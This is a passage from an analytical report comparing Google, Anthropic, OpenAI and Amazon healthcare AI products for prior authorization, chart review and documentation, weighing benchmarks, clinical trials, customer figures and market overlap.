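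2. They find the payer's criteria, often on the payer's website.
3. They search her chart for evidence. A scanned record from her physical therapist shows sessions from March 2 to April 10, which is 40 days. The doctor's note rounds this up to six weeks. Further down, the doctor typed that she has trouble lifting her right foot.
4. They submit the request and the supporting documents through a website, by fax or over the phone.
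5. A reviewer at the payer compares the documents with the policy.
6. The payer approves the request, denies it, or pends it, which means holding it until the clinic sends more information.
7. If the payer denies the request, the clinic can appeal.

A good request would start with the weak foot, which qualifies her for the scan no matter how long she spent in therapy. A clerk looking for proof of six weeks' treatment might leave out the weak foot, and a strict reviewer could then deny the scan over two missing days.

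The table shows what each company has documented for these steps.

| Step | Gemini for healthcare | Claude for Healthcare | OpenAI for Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether the scan needs approval | Checks benefits, but approval rules not stated | Looks up Medicare's coverage rules | Not stated |
| Find the criteria | Uses the payer's policy, source not stated | Medicare's database, or a policy the customer adds | Hospital's own documents, if they include the policy |
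| Gather chart evidence | Reads Epic and Oracle Health | Reads the records it receives | Reads what staff supply, with an Epic link in pilot |
| Submit | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Review | Compares the request with the policy | Compares the request with the policy | Not stated |
| Decide | Leaves the decision to a reviewer | Proposes a decision for a reviewer | Not stated |
| Appeal | Drafts the appeal | Gathers evidence for either side | Drafts letters, but appeals not stated |

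### Preparing and sending the request

Google describes more help for the clinic than the other three companies do. Its agent would read the woman's chart through the Epic connector, compare the therapist's record and the doctor's examination with the policy, and warn staff that the sessions stop two days short of the policy's requirement. It should also identify the weakness in her foot, but only if the model recognises one typed sentence as a sign of nerve damage.

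Google has not explained how the agent gets the insurer's policy. Insurers revise these often, and a hospital may deal with dozens of plans. If staff still have to find and upload the right version, they will still be doing one of the more tedious parts of the job.

With OpenAI's product, staff do more of the work. A clerk would open one of OpenAI's prior authorization templates, add the therapist's record and the doctor's note, and get back a draft letter. OpenAI's *Healthcare* (2026), an April guide for clinicians, mentions preparing prior authorizations, but none of its nine example prompts is for one. They cover tasks such as diagnosis, treatment plans, clinical notes and patient instructions. A hospital could now build an agent in the workspace to gather the evidence as well, but it would have to design and test the agent itself.

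Claude can collect coverage rules and patient records for a provider too. Anthropic's one ready-made skill for prior authorization, however, is for the payer.

None of the three companies describes its product sending the finished request to the payer. This is surprising in Google's case, because an earlier Google product did so. Google Cloud (2023) announced claims tools that included a service from a partner, Myndshft, which checked the patient's benefits, looked for errors and missing information in the request, and submitted it to the health plan. UiPath, a launch partner for the new agent, sells software that can fill in web forms, so a hospital might be able to use it to automate submission. Until Google documents automated submission, a hospital should assume that its staff will still send the request.

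### Anthropic's review skill

Anthropic published the instructions in its *Prior Authorization Review Skill*, so outsiders can examine its method more closely than Google's or OpenAI's. The skill divides the payer's work into two stages.

In the first stage, Claude reads the request form and medical records. It checks the doctor against the national provider registry, looks up the diagnosis and procedure codes, and searches Medicare's coverage policies. It then compares the clinical facts with the policy's criteria and recommends approving the request, denying it or leaving it pending. In the second stage, a reviewer confirms or overrides the recommendation, and Claude writes the letter to the provider. An approval letter includes an authorization number and the dates it is valid. A denial letter includes the reasons, the relevant policy and notice of the provider's right to appeal.

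The unmodified skill would not work well for the woman's request, because it searches Medicare's policies and she has an employer plan. In the accompanying README, *prior auth review skill*, Anthropic warns that a private plan's own policies may differ and that the skill has not applied them. Her payer would have to add its policy for the recommendation to be useful. It would also need to change the list of required files, which includes imaging reports and laboratory results. Those suit Anthropic's sample case, a lung biopsy, but a patient waiting for her first back scan may have neither.

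Anthropic claims that the skill cuts a review from 30 to 60 minutes to under five, but its own estimates add up to four to six minutes, with three to four for the first stage and one to two for the second. It gives no test results to support the review times with or without the skill. The skill will also save less time if the reviewer reads the records before confirming, as a careful reviewer would.

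Anthropic's documents conflict on denials. According to the README, Claude by default recommends approving or pending a request, never denying it. The skill file lists automatic denials for an unverified doctor, an invalid code or an unmet criterion. The two files may come from different versions. One wrong digit in the doctor's registry number would lead to a proposed denial under the skill file's rules, but to a request for a correction under the README's. A payer can edit these rules and needs to read them before processing real requests.

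The skill file also advertises automatic approval for 40% to 60% of clear-cut cases, but the README requires a person to review every recommendation. Anthropic's *How to use the Prior Auth Review sample skill with Claude* likewise tells customers to have a human reviewer verify the skill's checks.

Google's skill for payers seems to stop before proposing a decision, since the accounts of the launch don't mention one. Google Cloud's material for programmers does include recommendations from AI models, in a design for insurers that want to build their own review system. OpenAI describes no function for payers' reviewers, although an insurer could build one with its API.

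### Limits on automated denials

US law restricts automated denials more than automated approvals. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act took effect on January 1, 2025. It requires a licensed physician or other qualified professional to review and decide any denial, delay or change of care that involves AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI for Prior Authorization Appeals* (2026). By 2026, four more states, including Arizona and Maryland, had set limits. Federal rules also require a suitable professional to review medical necessity denials in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run.

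State insurance laws generally don't cover employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, as many large companies do. So the woman with back pain could live in California and still not be protected by its law.

A human decision can also be very quick. ProPublica reported in 2023, in a figure cited by IntuitionLabs, that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds signing off on each denial of a payment claim that software had marked for rejection. Nobody can read a medical record in that time. An agent that writes a persuasive reason for each denial could make such quick approvals harder to detect. A payer could guard against this by having reviewers open the cited records before confirming a denial, and by recording how long each review takes.

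### When providers and payers both use agents

Google's launch customers include both hospitals, which request prior authorization, and insurers, which review the requests. Highmark owns hospitals, so it could use the agent both to prepare a request and to review it when one of those hospitals treats a patient it insures.

In the hopeful view, this would speed up agreement. If the clinic's agent checks the request against the payer's policy, it can warn staff about the two missing days before they submit it. The doctor adds the weak foot, and the payer approves the scan the same day. Denials over missing documents should fall the most, because software is good at checking whether a file is complete. Staff on both sides could then spend their time on cases where they disagree about the medicine.

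For that to work, both agents need the same version of the policy and must interpret it the same way. The woman's plan requires "six weeks" of treatment. The clinic's agent could cite the doctor's note, and the payer's agent could cite the therapist's dates. Both citations would be accurate, and the dispute would continue until someone decided which record counts. Buying the same software would not settle it, and if the same model prepared and reviewed the request, it might overlook the weak foot both times.

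The less hopeful view is that making paperwork easier would produce more of it. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 denials a month, has time to appeal the strongest 300, and wins 270. With an agent drafting the letters, it appeals all 1,000 and wins half of the additional 700. Those 350 extra approvals make the agent well worth buying. The payer now has more than three times as many appeals to answer, which gives it a reason to buy an agent too.

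The payer could also ask for more evidence or require approval for more services, since each review would cost it less. Some of the savings from prior authorization probably come from the inconvenience itself, because a doctor who expects 20 minutes of forms may decide against a scan of doubtful value. If an agent removes the inconvenience, doctors may order more scans, and payers may look for another way to limit them.

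Patients can also add to the volume. OpenAI's *Beating the paperwork that stands between patients and care* describes how Rich Kaplan, who has a rare clotting disorder, used ChatGPT to win approval for a drug to protect his kidneys. His insurer had already denied both the prior authorization and his doctor's letter asking for an exception. OpenAI chose to publish a success, so the story can't show how often this works, but payers should expect more appeals from people who would once have given up.

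There is little evidence yet for either view. Waystar, which sells billing software to providers, says its AI prevented more than $15 billion in denied claims in less than a year and cut the time spent on appeals by 90% (HIT Consultant). If the 90% figure is even roughly right, appeals are already much cheaper to write. The $15 billion figure is an estimate of what payers would otherwise have denied, and neither figure shows how payers responded. AcademyHealth (2026), a health research organisation, points to reports from June 2026 that found far higher denial rates for care after a hospital stay. Those reports show where denials are concentrated, but higher rates alone don't show whether AI played a part.

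Nobody seems to have published a study of what happens when both sides use agents. The companies testing Google's preview could do one by comparing the number of requests, denials and appeals, and the days until a final answer, before and after they start using it. This would be easiest for Highmark, which has data from both sides. Its results might look better than other companies', though, because its hospitals and insurer have less reason to fight each other.

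For now, the hopeful view is more convincing for missing paperwork, because both the payer and the provider gain from a complete file. When they disagree over whether a patient needs the care, the less hopeful view is more convincing, because the payer saves money that the provider would have received.

### What standard interfaces can do without an agent

A 2024 rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, will automate part of this process by other means. From January 1, 2027, payers must offer electronic interfaces for prior authorization in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) and the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces. Providers will be able to use their own software to check whether a service needs approval and which documents to send, submit the request and receive the payer's decision.

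The rule doesn't cover drugs or most employer plans, so the woman's insurer doesn't have to offer the interface for her scan. Congress may change prior authorization further. AcademyHealth reports that a House bill on the subject passed its committee 42 to 0 and has nearly 300 co-sponsors.

Epic launched its new check for approval requirements before the deadline. *Epic Launches Coverage Requirements Discovery API* (Pennic, 2026) reports that four health systems (Ochsner, Froedtert ThedaCare, Denver Health and Summit Health) were using it in August 2026. When a doctor orders a scan or a clerk schedules one, Epic's software checks with the payer whether the scan needs approval and shows the answer on the same screen. UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and Network Health were already answering these requests, and 16 more insurers were testing the connection. The check replaces phone calls, website searches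 and the spreadsheets clinics use to track each payer's rules.

Epic's check completes the first step without a language model. It is probably more reliable than an agent because it gets the answer from the payer's own system, while an agent can misread a policy document or use an old copy.

The check uses a FHIR-based standard called Coverage Requirements Discovery. The group that developed it has published two companion standards. One lets the payer send a questionnaire, which the EHR fills in as far as it can from coded data. The other carries the finished request to the payer and returns the decision. If payers and EHR vendors adopt all three, ordinary software could check whether a scan needs approval, retrieve the criteria, collect some of the evidence and submit the request, a step that none of the three AI companies describes.

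For the woman with back pain, the questionnaire might ask how long she had physical therapy and whether she has new weakness in a leg. The EHR could fill in her age, diagnosis and procedure code, but probably not the two clinical answers, because the therapy dates are in a scanned document and the weak foot is mentioned in a typed note. An agent could find both and suggest answers with their sources. But the doctor who examined her that morning could answer the leg question in a few seconds, and a "yes" would be enough under her plan's policy. The payer's ordinary software could then approve the scan immediately.

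An agent would be more useful when the person filling in the form has never met the patient, or when the evidence is spread over hundreds of pages. It would also help with appeals, which require an argument about a particular case, and with payers that don't offer the standard interfaces. A hospital considering an agent could turn on those interfaces first, then measure how much of the 20 minutes per request is left.

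## What has been measured

By early December 2026, no one, including Google, appeared to have published measured results for Gemini for healthcare. The product was less than four weeks old, and *Google turns Gemini towards medical paperwork* (Tate, 2026) had reported on launch day that it was still in preview. The 28 hours a week that Kurian cited in the launch post is a measure of the problem, not of how much the agent reduces it.

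Buyers therefore have to rely on evidence about rival products, earlier Google tools and the underlying AI models. Customer figures show that an organisation uses a product and is willing to praise it publicly, but they rarely show what would have happened without it. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, show what a model can do under fixed conditions. Researchers need a comparison group to find out whether software changed the work or the patients' health.

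### Figures from customers

Amazon has the most detailed customer result. UC San Diego Health uses Amazon Connect Health to confirm callers' identities. AWS reports that this saves one minute per call, frees 630 staff hours a week, and has cut abandoned calls by 30%, or as much as 60% in some departments.

The first two numbers are roughly consistent with the size of the health system. At one minute per call, 630 hours is 37,800 calls a week, or just under 2 million a year. AWS says the system has 3.2 million patient interactions a year, so the software would have to save a minute on about 61% of them. AWS doesn't define "interaction", but 61% is plausible if most are phone calls and less plausible if many are online messages. The 630 hours may also be an estimate made by multiplying one minute by the number of calls, in which case it isn't separate evidence.

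The hours equal about 16 full-time jobs. AWS says staff now spend them helping callers directly, so patients may get better service while the hospital's wage bill stays the same.

AWS reports a 30% reduction in abandoned calls but doesn't give the starting rate, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 7% or from 30% to 21%. If the hospital also hired staff or changed its phone menu during those months, those changes may explain part of the fall. AWS also doesn't report how often the software failed to identify a caller or matched one to the wrong patient. AWS's own health AI director gave the abandonment figure to TechTarget in March, so it is weak evidence of how well the prescription and booking functions work, which became generally available in November.

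Another Amazon customer, the EHR vendor Netsmart, says that use of ambient documentation rose 275% across its more than 1,300 client organisations. The percentage alone doesn't show how widely the tool is used, because an increase from four users to 15 would also be 275%. The growth suggests that clinicians are willing to use the tool, but it doesn't measure the time they save.

Google's closest equivalent comes from Highmark Health, which built an internal assistant, Sidekick, with earlier Google Cloud tools. MedCity News reported that Highmark valued the resulting productivity and efficiency gains at nearly $28 million in 2025. Use had grown from about 1 million interactions to more than 6 million prompts in about a year. If those prompts produced the $28 million, each was worth a little under $5, or almost five minutes of work for an employee whose time costs $60 an hour. Drafting a long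 document could easily save more time than that, but a prompt might save none if the employee has to rewrite the answer.

MedCity News does not report how Highmark calculated its estimate, and the time saved only saves money if the company uses it for something else. Sidekick also served staff across the whole business, so the result is weak evidence of what a hospital would gain from Google's healthcare skills.

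### How MedAgentBench and HealthBench work

Anthropic and OpenAI both cited benchmarks when they launched their healthcare products in January. Anthropic used MedAgentBench and a test of medical calculations to argue that Claude Opus 4.5 was a major step forward. OpenAI used its own benchmark, HealthBench, for GPT-5.2. HealthBench tests different abilities from MedAgentBench.

MedAgentBench tests whether an AI agent can use an electronic health record (EHR). *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, describes a simulated EHR with 100 de-identified patient profiles from Stanford and 300 tasks written by two internal medicine physicians. The agent might have to find a patient's latest potassium result, decide whether it is low, calculate a replacement dose and order it. It sends a GET request to read data and a POST request to enter an order, and has to finish within eight rounds.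 The score is the percentage of tasks it completes.

The best model in the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*. GPT-4o completed 64% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 62%. Those models are several generations old. A second version of the benchmark added calculation tools and a memory that gives the agent new instructions after each failure, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the originals.

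Researchers also disagree about what MedAgentBench verifies. *ClinEnv* (2026) says MedAgentBench scores the state of the database after the agent acts, but Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, say it doesn't verify that an action changed the record. They also point out that most of its tasks are single steps, such as retrieving one result or placing one order, whereas a specialist's work on a case may need dozens.

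HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own marking scheme written by physicians, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The model being tested has no health record to search, and another AI model marks its answers. If a patient with stomach pain mentions black stools, the scheme might give 10 points for urging him to get care today and 5 for asking about ibuprofen, and take away 8 for suggesting that he wait. An answer that urges care but doesn't ask about ibuprofen would earn 10 of 15 points, or 67%.

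OpenAI warned in January against reading its scores as percentage accuracy, so that 67% doesn't mean the answer was two-thirds correct. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* gives results from a harder version of the test: 43.7 for answers written by physicians, 48.1 for the base GPT-5.4 model and 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for individual professionals. The physicians probably scored 43.7 because their answers were shorter and left out points in the marking scheme, not because they were wrong more than half the time. The 11-point gap between the base model and the product suggests that search tools and instructions can matter as much as a new model.

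OpenAI has advantages on its own test. GPT-5.4 grades HealthBench Professional, and a model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. HTN reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries helped build the original HealthBench. OpenAI says that feedback from more than 260 physicians in 60 countries informed its models' training. These are probably the same physicians, in which case OpenAI trained its models partly on feedback from people who helped build the benchmark.

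OpenAI's GPT scored highest on open-ended medical conversations in an outside comparison published in *Nature Medicine*. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports scores of 88.0% for GPT, 79.3% for Gemini and 77.0% for Claude. All three beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate, specialised reference tools for clinicians, which scored just over 60%. Gemini led on US medical licensing questions with 97.4%.

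### Newer tests in health records

Gemini did much worse when researchers asked it to do a doctor's work in an electronic health record (EHR). Liu and colleagues at Stanford adapted 100 tasks from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for written advice. The agent uses FHIR to read and change altered copies of real patients' records in a test EHR. For each task, it has to find the relevant facts, reach a decision, place orders and write up the plan, which takes an average of 27 tool calls.

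In one example on Liu and colleagues' project page, a patient whose body makes too little cortisol reports fatigue and unstable blood pressure. The agent must check the current hydrocortisone dose and recent tests, decide whether the dose is high enough, propose a change, refer the patient to a cardiologist, and plan what to do if the symptoms continue. Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six checkpoints in the attempt shown.

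| Model | Completed in a single attempt | Completed at least once in three | Completed all three times | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28.0% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 18.0% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.9% | 18.0% | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 9.3% | 3.0% | 30.4 |

An agent fails the whole task if it misses one checkpoint. Tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average, so an agent with a 90% chance of passing each one would complete only about half of the tasks. Many failures were omissions, such as a missing dose or monitoring plan, and outright wrong conclusions were rare in the two best models.

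GPT-5.5 was also more consistent than its average suggests. If all the tasks were equally hard, a model that succeeds 46% of the time would complete the same task three times in a row only about 10% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so on 28% of tasks and never completed about 43% of them. A hospital could work with such an agent if it knew in advance which tasks the agent completes reliably and which it never completes.

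About a fifth of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints involved actions. Often the agent described the right order in its note but never created the order. Such failures matter less for Gemini for healthcare, which doesn't write to patient charts, than errors in finding and interpreting facts. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, wrote that a patient was not taking a stomach acid drug when the chart listed pantoprazole. A summary with that mistake could lead a doctor to prescribe a second drug of the same kind.

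Gemini's 6% may reflect the test setup as much as the model. Liu and colleagues ran every model in the same simple agent program, not in the companies' own software. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents audit medical reasoning in health records, ran the Claude, GPT and Gemini models in their makers' own coding agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.668 out of 1, compared with 0.666 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.703 for Claude Opus 5, which had the highest average. Gemini scored highest of all 16 models on cases where information was lacking. It did less well on ambiguous cases, scoring 0.526 compared with 0.667 for Opus 5. The man with abdominal pain and two conflicting allergy records would be an ambiguous case.

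These scores will go out of date quickly. GPT-5.5 came out a month after GPT-5.4 and scored nearly 19 points higher on Stanford's tasks. The companies have since released stronger models, but a newer model isn't always better at healthcare tasks. Opus 4.7 scored slightly below Opus 4.6 on Stanford's tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored below GPT-5.5 in *CliniCARE-Bench*. A hospital would need to test each new version before switching.

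### How one word can change a chart search

A November experiment from Oracle Health, one of the two EHR vendors whose records Google's agent reads, shows that a small cause can make an agent fail. In *PatientFlowSynth*, Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built charts for 225 synthetic patients and asked an agent to check claims, such as that a patient received a vaccine at the last completed visit. The agent had to say whether the chart supported the claim, contradicted it, contained conflicting evidence or had too little evidence, and cite the exact records behind its answer.

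FHIR labels a completed visit "finished", not "completed". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fully succeeded on 40.7% of tasks when the question used only the ordinary word, and on 51.3% when the researchers told it about the FHIR label. They changed nothing else in the chart, the tools or the question.

As a side effect, the hint lowered the model's rate of correct answers from 49.2% to 29.3% on cases where the chart didn't contain enough evidence. Without the hint, the model could search for the wrong label, find nothing and report insufficient evidence. That answer was sometimes right, even though the model hadn't looked at the relevant records. With the hint, it found more of the records but misread some of them.

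The same thing could happen with an allergy search. If the agent uses the wrong search term and reports that it found no allergies, the doctor can't tell whether the chart lists no allergies or the search failed. A test that checks only the final answer wouldn't catch the problem either.

A Google customer could put the FHIR hint in a skill, but Cuturrufo and colleagues found that the hint's benefit depended on the model. Google's platform routes tasks to different models, so a skill that works well with one could fail with another. The 40.7% comes from a strict measure, under which an agent could fail by citing an extra record. Luna also isn't OpenAI's strongest model, as it scored below GPT-5.6 Sol in *CliniCARE-Bench*.

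### Tests of administrative work

Google and its rivals put paperwork first, but most health record benchmarks test clinical tasks. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what the companies are selling. Its 135 tasks cover prior authorization, appeals and orders for medical equipment. The agent works on screen in a simulated EHR, two insurers' websites and a fax system, so it has to move a request from one organisation to another. None of the companies has documented its product doing this for prior authorization. A hospital could use the public tasks to test an agent before connecting it to a real insurer.

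Models already score well on a simpler test of doctors' paperwork. On November 19, Vals AI's *MedScribe* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 91.43%, Claude Fable 5.1 second with 91.29% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 third with 91.10%. These scores are so close that cost and speed are better reasons to choose between the models. Sonnet costs a fifth as much as Fable per token (the unit of text that AI companies bill for), but it used about twice as many tokens. Opus took more than seven minutes per test and Fable about three, a difference that matters little for a letter due the next day unless a doctor needs it before seeing the next patient.

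### The Penda Health studies

OpenAI's launch post also cited a study with real patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool called AI Consult at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of the clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

AI Consult runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background during a visit. When the clinician finishes a section of the record, the model checks it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician can ignore a yellow signal but has to acknowledge a red one before continuing, and always makes the final decision.

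Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool from January 30 to April 18, 2025. The researchers report 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with access made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment, 32% fewer in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

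In absolute terms, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Those figures imply that the comparison group made diagnostic errors in about a third of visits and treatment errors in more than half. In a clinic with a lower error rate, the same percentage reduction would help fewer patients.

The random assignment and blind ratings make this much stronger evidence than a customer testimonial. But OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and chose the physician raters. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed larger benefits than the physicians' ratings did, with 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors, which is a reason to be careful with benchmarks graded by AI models.

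The software also needed a lot of support from Penda's managers. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved only slightly less often than the comparison group, whose warnings the system recorded but didn't show. The effect grew after Penda added coaching, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. A hospital that switches on a similar tool without this support may see less benefit.

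Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt afterwards. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they weren't feeling better. Only about 39% of patients answered the calls.

A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, looked at patients' outcomes more closely. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, then counted treatment failures within 14 days.

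Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures to one more, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. Treatment failed less often than the researchers had expected, which made a difference harder to detect.

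Reviewers assessed 2,000 visits and more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. The tool cost about four cents per patient, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without it.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the model's red warnings. They considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the clinicians' choice was unjustified 72% of the time. In these clinics, people failed to act on good advice more often than they relied too heavily on the model, though overreliance is a real risk with medical AI.

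The Penda results support OpenAI's claim that its models can help reduce errors, but they don't show that ChatGPT for Healthcare does. AI Consult checks each visit automatically, while a doctor using ChatGPT has to decide to ask. AI Consult also ran on GPT-4o, which is much older than the models OpenAI now sells, so the results could understate the benefit of newer models. Kenyan clinical officers treating mostly infections may have more to gain from a second opinion than US specialists. A US hospital could build a similar tool with models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but it would have to run its own trial.

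### Trials of ambient documentation

Ambient documentation is the best-studied function the four companies sell, although the main trials tested other companies' products. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reviewed 13 studies of these tools. In one of the two best studies, Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual way of writing notes. Physicians' task-load scores fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla.

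The evidence on time is weaker. Across the studies in that review, the average effect was a reduction in documentation time, but the uncertainty was wide enough to include an increase. A second review, *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, describes a randomised trial at an academic centre in which note time fell by about 9.5%. For a note that normally takes six minutes, that saves about 34 seconds. Some of the drafts contained clinically significant errors that the physicians had to correct.

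The same review describes two more randomised trials. In one, groups of clinicians started using the tool at different times, and exhaustion and disengagement fell. In the other, participants switched between conditions, and burnout and note time fell. So the tools seem to make the work feel easier even when they save little time, perhaps because doctors no longer have to type during the visit.

Studies with weaker designs report larger gains. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of participants with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. It had no control group, so a quieter month or enthusiasm for a new tool could explain part of the change. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, which used simulated visits, documentation time fell by 69.1%, about seven times the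 reduction in the academic centre's trial, but the whole visit wasn't significantly shorter.

These trials show what tools like Amazon's ambient documentation can do, but Amazon's version could be more or less accurate than those tested. The trials are less relevant to Gemini for healthcare, whose five skills don't include writing a note from a recorded visit.

### Which product each result covers

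| Evidence | What it covers directly | Where else it is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego Health's call figures | Amazon's patient verification | Amazon's other telephone functions, weakly |
| Highmark's $28 million | Sidekick, built with earlier Google tools | Gemini for healthcare, weakly |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT for Clinicians | ChatGPT for Healthcare |
| Stanford, Oracle and *CliniCARE-Bench* record tests | Particular models in test software | Any product that runs those models |
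| Penda Health studies | AI Consult with GPT-4o | Similar tools built on OpenAI's API |
| Trials of ambient documentation | DAX Copilot, Nabla and similar tools | Amazon's ambient documentation |

None of these shows how often a chart summary leaves out something important, which is what a hospital testing Google's preview most needs to know. The hospital could measure this by having doctors review a sample of full charts without seeing the agent's summaries, then comparing the doctors' findings with those summaries.

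The sample would have to be fairly large. If the hospital checked 200 summaries and found no serious omissions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a doctor who reads 20 summaries a day would get one with a serious omission every three or four working days. If the hospital checked 2,000 summaries and found none, the upper limit would be about one every 33 working days. Reading 2,000 charts in full is expensive, but seven launch customers could share the work if they agreed on what counts as a serious omission.

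## Whether the companies are in a race, and who controls the records

The companies are only partly in a race, even though they made four healthcare launches in ten months. They share many customers, but their tasks overlap only in part. A single sale also often brings money to two or three of them, so one company's sale is not always another's loss.

### Shared customers

HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital chain in the US, was among the first users of ChatGPT for Healthcare in January and of Gemini for healthcare in November. It doesn't seem to have replaced OpenAI's product with Google's, since OpenAI still listed HCA as a launch partner in September. HCA may not be using either product to read many charts yet. Most of its hospitals keep their records in Meditech software, and the connections to record systems that OpenAI and Google have announced are for other vendors' software.

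Optum signed with Anthropic four months before appearing at Google's launch. *Optum Partners with Anthropic to Deploy Claude Across Healthcare Claims* (Pennic, 2026) reported in July that Optum would use Claude to process claims, collect payment and reduce paperwork for providers. The deal is part of a $3 billion AI programme for 2026 and 2027, so Anthropic's share is presumably much smaller. Pennic also mentioned a library of 117 customised language models at Optum, which suggests that Claude will be used alongside other models.

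The deal could affect organisations that have no contract with Anthropic, because Optum controls Change Healthcare, the dominant US claims clearinghouse. When the clinic bills for the man's CT scan, the claim may pass through Change on its way to an unrelated insurer. Optum could use Claude on far more than its own patients' bills, though Pennic didn't report that Claude would read every claim Change handles.

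Patients have sued over earlier automated tools at Optum, alleging that the tools led to improper denials in Medicare Advantage. Under the new arrangement, Claude suggests a next step and a clinician accepts, edits or dismisses it. Pennic wrote that clinicians can do this "in milliseconds", presumably to show how easy it is. A review that quick would be no better a safeguard than the 1.2-second sign-offs at Cigna.

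Stanford's organisations have spread their choices even more widely. Stanford School of Medicine is testing Google's product, Stanford Medicine Children's Health adopted OpenAI's, and Stanford Healthcare uses Claude. A name on a launch list shows only that someone in the organisation is trying the product, not that the organisation compared all four companies' products and rejected the rest.

### Where the tasks overlap

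The four companies compete most directly on chart summaries and prior authorization. The other three have no close equivalent to Amazon's telephone functions, but Epic has an agent for most of the same work.

| Task | Offered by | Epic's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a chart before a visit | Google, OpenAI, Amazon in preview, and Anthropic if the customer supplies the records | Art |
| Draft a note from a recorded visit | Amazon | Art |
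| Help patients book visits | Amazon | Emmie |
| Draft appeals against denials | Google, with help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's products | Penny |
| Review requests on a payer's behalf | Google and Anthropic | None of the three |

A hospital choosing a tool for one of these jobs may therefore compare Google or Amazon with Epic before it compares Google with Amazon. Amazon's software answers the telephone, while Epic's conversational assistant, Ask Emmie, answers patients' questions in Epic's patient portal, MyChart, but either could handle a question that a clerk would otherwise answer by phone.

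### Who is paid

Google's platform lets customers choose its rivals' models, and Anthropic sells Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Several companies can therefore earn money from one purchase.

| What a hospital or payer buys | Who bills it | Who else is likely to earn |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | OpenAI | The cloud companies that run OpenAI's models |
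| Claude from Anthropic | Anthropic | The cloud companies that run Claude |
| Claude through a cloud company | Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Gemini for healthcare with a Claude or GPT model | Google | Anthropic or OpenAI |
| Abridge's note-taking software | Abridge | OpenAI, whose API Abridge uses |
| Epic's note-taking tool | Epic | Microsoft, which helped develop it |

Investments tie the companies together too. Amazon and Google have each put billions of dollars into Anthropic, so both benefit when Anthropic wins a customer, even one that turned down their own product. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

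Google can also earn from a hospital's wider use of its cloud. Constantin reported that Google Cloud's revenue had doubled to $30.7 billion in the quarter before the launch. Subscriptions from seven early customers will add little to that, but a health system that moved its databases and computing to Google would pay for them every month, whichever AI model its doctors preferred.

The companies are more likely to take sales from each other once hospitals stop experimenting. Suppose a health system buys two assistants for 2,000 clinicians. At $30 per clinician per month, each assistant costs $720,000 a year. Most clinicians will settle on one summary to read before a visit, and the finance department will then ask why it is paying for the other assistant. The companies are competing to make the assistant that staff open by habit, and Epic starts with an advantage because its customers' clinicians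 already have its software open.

### What the record vendors control

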